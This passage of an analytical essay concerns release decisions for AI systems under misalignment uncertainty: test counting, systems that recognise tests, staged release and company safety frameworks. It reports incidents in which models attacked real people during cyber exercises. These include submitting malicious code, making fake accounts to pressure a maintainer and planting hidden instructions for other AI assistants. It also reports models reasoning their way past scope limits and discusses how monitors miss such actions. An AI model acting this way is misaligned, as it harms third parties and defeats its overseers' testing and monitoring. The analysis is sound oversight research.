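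The protections also work better for systems that give estimates than for systems that act by themselves. A user can treat a 99% estimate as 76%, but can't discount a sent email or a changed file in the same way. For systems that take such actions, the nearest equivalents are limits on what they can do without approval. These limits can fail, as the limit on internet access did in Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity exercises.

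Herrmann and colleagues show that trusting an AI system with everything is almost never justified. Releasing a general-purpose system requires much less, because the system only has to do well on average over the tasks people will actually bring, not be the better choice on every conceivable task. But the developer has to predict those tasks, which is difficult because the release itself changes them. People find new uses for a capable system, and the system may open up options nobody had before.

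All three models cover a single decision, but users return to the same system many times. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who hears how confident an AI agent claims to be about each task, then either pays it to do the task or does the task herself. She doesn't know how capable the agent is, or whether it is honest or cares only about its fees. Arghal and colleagues prove that, over two periods, an agent that cares only about fees never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame a failed task on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without losing her trust. An agent that expects to fail may also understate its confidence so that she does the task herself and never sees it fail.

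Arghal and colleagues then put an AI system in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this kind of reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy could not recover it. Cutting back confident reports, as Dworczak and Smolin recommend, would limit the harm but would not restore the missing information.

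Repeated interaction can help too, because the user sees results and can stop relying on a system that does badly. Arghal and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Joel Sobel, in which an adviser with its own aims is more honest at first to build credibility. This early honesty helps a developer, but a system that behaves well to earn trust gives little evidence of what it would do once trusted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent could also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

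This weakens the earlier argument for starting small, which assumed that a small release would reveal the system's type. If a misaligned system behaves well while its release is small, the developer learns nothing from the trial and releases it fully anyway. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn whether to delegate by trial and error, and in their simulations a standard learning method usually settles on the right choice. They add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A developer that wants to learn from a small release therefore has to include some of the high-stakes work it hoped to postpone.

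## What alignment tests can rule out

Calibration by detection error assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in the work the test represents. If this holds, ruling out a given rate of serious misaligned action is mostly a matter of counting.

Suppose the developer runs n independent tests and sees no serious misaligned action. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A clean record therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, every rate above about

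3/n.

A developer needs about 150 clean tests to rule out the break-even rate of 2%, or about 236 tests in total if one of them produces an incident. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n would pass all n tests only about one time in 20. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the developer knew before testing. A clean record can also suggest that the developer's own estimate is too high. For example, a system with a failure rate of 1% would pass 500 tests in a row less than 1% of the time.

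Counting clean tests works well for frequent, moderate harms but badly for rare, enormous ones, because the number of tests needed grows with the harm one action does. If a serious misaligned action cancels the benefit of L tasks instead of 50, full release has a payoff of 1 − Lp, the break-even rate is 1/L, and the developer needs about 3L clean tests. If L is a million, that means 3 million tests. The runs in which Anthropic's systems broke into real computers lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. At ten hours per test, 150 tests take 1,500 hours, while 3 million take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years one after another. A developer can run many copies at once, but it would still need 3 million different, realistic exercises.

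Even a low rate of serious misaligned actions matters when a system is widely used. If a released system handles 100 million tasks a day and takes a serious misaligned action in one of every million, it takes about 100 such actions a day. Running 150 tests without seeing one cannot show whether the rate is that low.

### Testing where harm is likely

A developer needs fewer tests if it knows which parts of the system's work could allow a catastrophic action. Suppose only 1% of the work could. To show that the overall rate of catastrophic actions is below one in a million, the developer has to show that the rate within that 1% is below one in 10,000. This takes 30,000 clean tests instead of 3 million.

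The saving depends on the share of work that is risky and on the rest being safe, and the tests measure neither. If the risky share is really 5%, the same 30,000 tests cannot rule out an overall rate of five in a million.

Anthropic's incidents show how much the choice of test matters. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests and training for signs that a system had reached the real internet. It found no other case as severe as the four it knew of, which together involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. Repeating the exercises the auditors already had would not have helped. Two runs of an exercise Anthropic built later would have exposed the behaviour with a probability of 96%, because Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of that exercise.

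But the 80% is not an estimate for ordinary use either. If a system takes a serious misaligned action on 80% of such tasks and on none of the others, its overall rate reaches 2% when such tasks make up 2.5% of its work. If they make up only one task in 1,000, the overall rate is 0.08% and full release is easily worthwhile.

### A system that behaves well only under test

Of the two types of system described earlier, the better one takes a serious misaligned action on 0.5% of tasks and the worse one on 5.5%. The developer initially believes there is a 10% chance that its system is the worse type. If both types behave the same way under test as in use, the better type has a 37% chance of passing 200 tests without an incident, and the worse type has about a one in 80,000 chance. After 200 clean tests, the probability that the system is the worse type is therefore about 4 in a million.

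Under concealed misalignment, the worse type behaves exactly like the better type whenever someone tests it. Both types are then equally likely to pass, so the probability of the worse type stays at 10% and the detection-error probability stays at one half, however many tests the developer runs.

The worse type need not intend to deceive anyone. Training might have taught it to behave well in situations that look like tests, which would affect the evidence in the same way as deliberate deception.

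Concealment also undermines the robust rule, under which a developer prepares for the worst case in a limited set. If the set contains every case that tests can't reliably distinguish from the developer's best estimate, it has to include every rate of concealed misbehaviour, up to 100%. The same problem arises with the system that misbehaves only after a certain date. A developer that used this set would never release anything.

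The worse type may recognise only some of the tests, in which case the tests still provide some information. Suppose it behaves like the better type in the tests it recognises and shows its usual rate of 5.5% in the others.

| Share of tests the worse type recognises | Its probability after 200 clean tests | Clean tests needed to lower it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in a million | 92 |
| 50% | 0.07% | 186 |
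| 90% | 3.9% | 935 |
| 99% | 9.1% | 9,370 |
| 100% | 10% | no number is enough |

The number of tests a developer needs is inversely proportional to the share that the system doesn't recognise as tests. If the system recognises 99% of them, lowering that to 90% would help as much as running ten times as many.

In practice, the developer may suspect both worse types. If it assigns 8% probability to the type that misbehaves openly and 2% to the type that conceals its misbehavior, 200 clean tests nearly rule out the open type and raise the probability of the concealed type from 2% to 2.2%. The mean rate still falls from 1% to about 0.6%, so the tests were worth running. But nearly all the remaining doubt is about the concealed type, and further tests cannot reduce it. The developer's estimate now depends on the 2% it first assigned to that type.

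### How often systems recognise tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that alignment tests have to establish whether a system will misbehave when it has the chance, which is much harder than testing what it can do. A system shows that it has an ability by using it once, but behaving well in a test doesn't show that it will behave well elsewhere.

AI systems often recognize that they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes its tests before release, Anthropic called the rates of recognition significant and added that the system does not always mention it. Researchers therefore examine the system's internals as well as what it writes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that readings of the internals linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit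 transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older systems.

These figures do not show what the system would have done if it had not recognised the tests. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of recognition's effect on behaviour. If recognition always produced good behaviour and occurred at random in 43% of tests, 150 clean tests would provide as much evidence as about 86, and they would exclude only misbehaviour rates above about 3.5%. The developer could compensate by running 263 tests. But recognition may not be random. A system may most readily spot the tests that offer the most dramatic temptation, in which case the tests it mistakes for ordinary work would mostly be ones in which it had no reason to misbehave.

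Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two kinds of recognition that bias estimates of alignment in opposite directions. A system that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes the test exaggerate the danger. The test can understate the danger if the system realises its alignment is being tested and behaves better than usual. Both kinds of recognition can occur in the same run.

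Tests built from real work should be harder for a system to recognise as tests. OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour using what it calls deployment simulation, which is based on its internal coding traffic. But systems sometimes mistake even real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that awareness of being in a simulation appeared at a rate of 0.76% in internal use. Tests based on past traffic also omit any new uses people find for the system after release.

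### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by UK AISI. This was separate from the four incidents in Anthropic's own exercises. The institute had given several AI systems a "capture the flag" challenge, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

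UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, a system took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 36%, and this range applies only to this challenge.

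In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get into the network through an unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "a severe form of dishonesty" and the institute admitting that its own design choices helped enable it.

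During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, clearer instructions might have been the remedy. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it did by replaying the run. On long tasks, a system periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the system continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses and no internet access.

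Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. Applying the counting rule in reverse gives an attack rate of at least 89% in this situation. When the prompt also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The system's answers to questions suggested the opposite. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the other six systems compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three systems.

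A developer needs only seconds to ask a system what it would consider harmful, compared with hours to watch it work. But the answers here would have supported an estimate close to zero for the chance of an attack, even though the system attacked every time. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they say they lack the details of the training needed to confirm this.

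The researchers also examined the systems' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 12%, it cited clocks showing 2026, which was the correct year. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", since less capable systems from the same company made such arguments less often.

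### The same temptation in 100 scenarios

One incident might be a fluke, so the institute built 100 simulated cyber challenges and measured how often eight systems tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Each challenge started from a summary of failed attempts, which gave the systems more reason to try an unsanctioned route. The Opus and Mythos systems are Anthropic's, and the GPT systems are OpenAI's.

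| System | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
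| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

*From Järviniemi and colleagues.*

The two clean records, of 500 and 300 runs, cover the same 100 scenarios, repeated five times in the first and three times in the second. If the repeats add no information, the 3/n rule excludes only failure rates above about 3% for both records. If all the runs were independent, it would exclude rates above 0.6% for the first and 1% for the second.

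Another weakness of GPT-5.5's clean record is that the system mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, not because it judged the attack wrong. A more capable system with the same inclinations might find an attack that works, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this could help explain why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If so, the attack rate measured in one system is a poor guide to its successor's, even if alignment stays the same.

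Opus 5.5's record is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic systems recognised the test much more often and attacked much less, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. Recognition may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which might have been more careful with real people. In 89% of runs it wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated, as they were.

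Anthropic is more hopeful about its newer systems. In its September assessment of the four other incidents, it suggested that changes in training had reduced biased reasoning. It also found that adding alignment training reduced it on a test that was not used in the training. This is some evidence of real improvement, but it comes from another test.

A developer that cannot choose between the explanations can average over them. Suppose a new system attacks in 1% of test runs, while its predecessor attacked in 60%. The new system may have improved, or it may recognise the test and still attack 60% of the time in similar situations in real use. If the developer thinks these explanations are equally likely, its mean estimate for real use is 30.5%. The robust rule, applied to both explanations, would use 60%.

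UK AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the system thinks it is in a simulation, because systems have made the same claim while attacking real targets. A developer should discount good behaviour in a test that the system recognised, but be reluctant to excuse bad behaviour for the same reason. This policy will sometimes hold back a system that would never have harmed a real person.

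### What the pre-release estimate missed

In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than most of its earlier systems. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 then tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because in 153 of its 200 runs Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, and it might have gone further without that limit. Even so, the overall comparison before release did not show so large a difference in one kind of work.

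Anthropic had already reported in its pre-release assessment that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It later described the incidents as more severe instances of these known failings. Anthropic had therefore identified the possible behaviours better than it had estimated how bad they could get. Someone reading the assessment would have had reason to guard against recklessness, but no basis for estimating how often it would occur.

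Anthropic also misread the incidents at first, writing in July that its systems had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about a system's beliefs based on what the system said. When researchers showed the same outputs to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the surrounding task, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous.

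In another of the incidents, an internal research system stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the system kept attacking in most cases. A single good run can mislead because it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

The two organisations' findings support different estimates of how often this behaviour would occur after release. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the system to carry out a cyberattack. UK AISI found it in more than one scenario and in more than one company's systems, but its evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges. A developer who accepts both findings may still not know how often the behaviour occurs in, say, long accounting or engineering jobs where the permitted route is blocked. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August 2026 risk assessment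 that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

### When a limited release is worth it

When tests can't represent real use, a developer can try limited real use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of an earlier Anthropic system, notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review had cleared the system. It concludes that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on release in stages.

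A trial can be worthwhile even when full release is not. Suppose the developer puts a 35% probability on the worse type, each task therefore has an expected payoff of −0.125, and there are 10,000 tasks. Releasing the system for all of them would lose 1,250 on average. A trial on 200 tasks would lose only 25 on average, and the developer could almost always tell the type from the number of incidents, provided it sees them all. If the system turned out to be the better type, the developer could then release it for the other 9,800 tasks. The expected gain from this plan, including the trial, is about 4,750.

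A developer following Wald's rule would refuse even the trial, because in the worst case the 200 tasks lose 350 and no release follows. The rule gives no weight to the benefits a successful trial could lead to. Other cautious rules avoid this problem. A developer using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a probability range of 5% to 40% for the worse type, would run the trial but reject full release. One using minimax regret would also run the trial, since never trying a good system would forgo 7,500.

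Cogley, Colacito, Hansen and Sargent studied experiments of this kind in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2008). Their central bank has two models, only one of which allows it to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment. It has a reason to experiment because it could learn which model is right. They then let the bank fear that the models are wrong, or that its weights on them are wrong, and found that the two fears change its policy in different ways.

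The same is true of the release trial. Its expected payoff is positive unless the probability of the worse type is above 95%, so doubt about the weights hardly matters. But doubt about the models can matter a great deal, because if the worse type behaves like the better one until full release, the developer loses about 1,075 on average instead of gaining 4,750.

A trial also provides no evidence about incidents that nobody notices. If the developer notices only a fifth of serious misaligned actions, 200 tasks without a reported incident reduce the probability of the worse type from 10% to about 1.5%, rather than to the 4 in a million that would follow if the developer noticed them all. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the same weakness in the year's incidents: "The common failure was that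 they weren't being monitored."

Monitoring can be more misleading if it works less well on worse systems. Anthropic found that monitors which review a system's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Its monitors that block actions in real time did reliably catch this behaviour. Suppose a monitor detects every serious misaligned action by the better type of system and none by the worse. A clean record over 200 tasks then raises the probability of the worse type from 10% to 23%, because the better type would probably have had a detected incident by then. A developer that took the record at face value would instead lower that probability.

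### How quickly to expand

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may prove dangerous. They assume that society learns about the danger over time. In their model, the best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

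The counting rule gives a similar pattern for a single release. After m tasks without an incident, the rate could still be as high as about 3/m, so if the next stage is k times as large, the developer should be prepared for up to 3k serious misaligned actions in it on average. That is about six if the release doubles and about 30 if it grows tenfold. A developer that can contain six incidents but not 30 should double the release each time, taking small steps at first and large ones later. Starting from 200 tasks, it would pass a million after 13 doublings.

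Each stage has to last long enough for incidents to come to light, because a hidden flaw in a program the system writes may not do damage until months later. The developer also needs to be able to shrink the release if the results are bad. The arithmetic holds only while the next stage brings the same kinds of task. If the developer admits a new group of users, or lets the system send money or run other machines, the system's clean record doesn't cover the new work, and the developer has to start counting from zero for that work.

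## Which rule developers follow in practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes the dangers the company tests for and the protections it will add before it releases a dangerous system. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists examples from California, New York and the European Union. The companies don't use economists' names for decision rules, but how they act when the evidence is unclear shows which rule they follow. A company following the best-estimate rule acts on its central estimate, while one following the robust rule acts as though the danger were real until it can show otherwise.

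### When Anthropic could not rule out danger

The frameworks deal mostly with misuse. A company names a capability that would help malicious users do great harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a known biological weapon, and adds safeguards once a system has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required the company to show that a new system was well below each such threshold. If it could not, even because its tests were inconclusive, it had to act as though the system had crossed the threshold.

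Anthropic acted in this spirit eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and every earlier system had needed only ASL-2. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger ASL-3 protections without establishing that it needed them, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this system. The protections included filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security measures against theft of the system's weights.

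In one trial described in the system card for Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the system's help scored 63% on average and those who had only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that 5 or more would add significant risk. On this trial alone, a developer following the best-estimate rule would have kept the weaker safeguards. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the true scores were 76% and 12%, at the edges of those margins, the ratio would be above 6.

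Anthropic's caution had limits. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need the even stronger ASL-4 protections, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller system released the same day, did not need ASL-3.

The decision looks like the robust rule, but a Bayesian could easily have agreed with it. The two rules lead to different decisions mainly when caution sacrifices a lot of value, and safeguards sacrifice much less than holding a system back. Suppose that, if the system lacks the dangerous capability, each task is worth 1 without safeguards and 0.95 with them. If it has the capability, misuse lowers these values to −1 and 0.75. The robust rule favours releasing with safeguards, since the worst result is then 0.75. A Bayesian would make the same choice if the chance of the dangerous capability were above about 3%.

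A developer that is careful about which standard applies can still make that standard less demanding. Just before the release, a policy took effect that relaxed ASL-3 security. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights from theft by staff who already had access to the computers that handle them.

OpenAI has made similar choices. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. In August 2026, it decided to slow the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The Astra decision is better evidence of a robust rule, since delaying a release burdens a developer more than adding a filter.

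### Ability and intent

A developer assessing misuse can assume bad intent, because some of its millions of users will be malicious. The developer only has to estimate what the system would enable them to do. With misalignment, the developer is also uncertain about what the system itself is inclined to do. It can argue either that the system is unable to do serious harm or that the system is unlikely to try.

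An argument that a system is unable to do serious harm holds whatever the system intends. In the running example, if the worst action within the system's power did a harm of less than 1 instead of 50, full release would do more good than harm even if the system misbehaved on every task. This argument gets weaker as systems become more capable, and developers then have to rely more on their estimates of what the systems intend.

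In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* proposed checking whether a system has a "baseline instrumental reasoning ability" that could let it undermine human control if the company added no further protections. This approach makes no assumption about whether the system would try to. But Google DeepMind called it exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this version combines misalignment with the automation of machine-learning research, and criticises it for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

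OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to misalignment when OpenAI uses systems internally, but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against such misalignment. It also says OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has separate risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation.

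Anthropic's policy was also mainly about misuse at first. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed misalignment risk as practice for possible future obligations and found it "very low, but not fully negligible". According to GovAI, Anthropic was at that time committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a system reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes regular reports in which it argues how large the overall risk is. The company still has to make a case for safety, but it no longer promises to stop unilaterally if it cannot.

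| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | July 2026 | April 2025, with additions in May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Misuse | Dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards | Dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards | Dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards |
| Misalignment | A report estimates the overall risk | Safeguards depend mainly on cyber capability | Combined with automated research |
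| Who decides | Company leadership | Company leadership, with advice from an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Example of unclear evidence | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Slower release of Astra | Left to internal judgment |

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the latest full assessment of misalignment in a released system. Mowshowitz notes that the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 covers only what has changed since then. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5, which customers were already using, and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2, both as they stood on July 15. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment is low.

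The argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular situations. For each kind,

expected harm = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic's risk assessment uses the Bayesian rule's calculation, but with verbal ratings instead of numbers. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and considers severe, widespread misalignment that it has not noticed "very unlikely". It also rates the expected harm from situation-specific misalignment as low, but with less confidence.

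Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" rating. Earlier systems, the training of Mythos 5 and Model 2, and alignment tests gave no sign of such misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained systems to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic says that two of these reasons make the misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four reasons can justify "very unlikely" if they are largely independent.

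But they share an important assumption: that the systems are bad at hiding misbehaviour from the people and programs that oversee them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence is that, in tests, the systems were poor at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, leaving things out of what they wrote, and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the assumption is probably true for now, but notes that a system with strong hidden abilities might also recognise these tests.

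Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of severe, unnoticed misalignment is 0.1% if the systems are bad at hiding it and 5% if they are good at it, and the developer puts 10% on their being good at it. The mean is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

A developer that simply accepted the assumption would use 0.1%, about a sixth of the correct figure.

Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop most harm from known or situation-specific misalignment, because a system would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe and monitors would catch at least one. A monitor that caught 30% of attempts would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time, if its misses were random. But Anthropic admits that its monitoring leaves gaps that a system sufficiently aware of its situation could predict. A filtering stage that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185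 also discarded most of the real alarms in two of the cases Anthropic measured.

Monitoring would help less against widespread, unnoticed misalignment. Anthropic calls it only "somewhat likely" that monitoring could prevent catastrophic harm in that case. Mowshowitz considers even this too optimistic, because misalignment that escaped every test and monitor would probably escape the safeguards too. In the formula, a high probability of unnoticed misalignment should be paired with a high share of unprevented harm, and rating each factor separately can hide this connection.

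### What uncertainty changed

Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". After the change, Anthropic still released new systems. Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, both with alignment risk rated "low".

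Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those systems shows that the company treats the two kinds of danger differently. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the systems could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and this uncertainty was a reason it kept the same biological safeguards as before. For alignment, however, the card's summary does not connect the higher rating to any limit on the release.

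Uncertainty affected decisions before release. At first, Anthropic used Model 2 internally only where it had better controls. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

### Neither a set nor a tolerance

A developer using the robust rule must specify which behaviour models it guards against and how much error it will tolerate. The closest Anthropic comes to defining such a set is a list of eight ways a misaligned system could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for later systems to exploit, and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that having an answer to eight known dangers gives little assurance about one nobody has thought of. The list also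 describes kinds of harm without specifying how far the system's behaviour might depart from the developer's estimate, so it cannot be used to calculate a worst-case rate.

The same report does give numbers for biological weapons. For each well-resourced group that might try to develop a new one, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt and a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. If it succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Its estimates of the overall risk range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten such groups.

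Mowshowitz objects that even the top of this range may be too low, because the model itself could be wrong. For example, he thinks Anthropic greatly underestimates the chance of an accidental release. Sims made much the same complaint about economists.

Even so, outsiders can see these biological estimates and argue with them. Neither Anthropic's argument on misalignment nor the other two companies' frameworks seem to contain an equivalent, such as the highest rate of serious misaligned action the company would accept. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. In the running example, a developer could call both 0.1% and 1.9% low, although ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests and ruling out rates above 1.9% would take fewer than 160. Cotra says more generally that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk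 that others could verify or falsify.

### Who checks the estimate

The developer collects the evidence, writes the argument and makes the decision. Outside reviewers are a partial check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument for METR, an independent evaluator. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not whether it left something out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the outcome as METR questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

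Reviewers have since gained better access. According to a Japanese news report, Anthropic began in October 2026 to give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR also had extensive private data when it reviewed another part of the August report, on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company believed its systems had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it "plausible" that the systems had already crossed the threshold. Under the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4, that possibility would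 have been enough for the company to act as though they had crossed it. An earlier METR review found that Anthropic had based its February judgment on this question mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its systems had become too good for most of the tests.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also demand an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the trust did not demand one in August.

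Government pressure may make outside checks routine. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to choose their auditors before the standards are ready. Cotra worries more generally about choosing auditors before setting standards. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but can hardly verify an estimate of misalignment without an accepted way to measure misalignment.

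### Too loose or too strict

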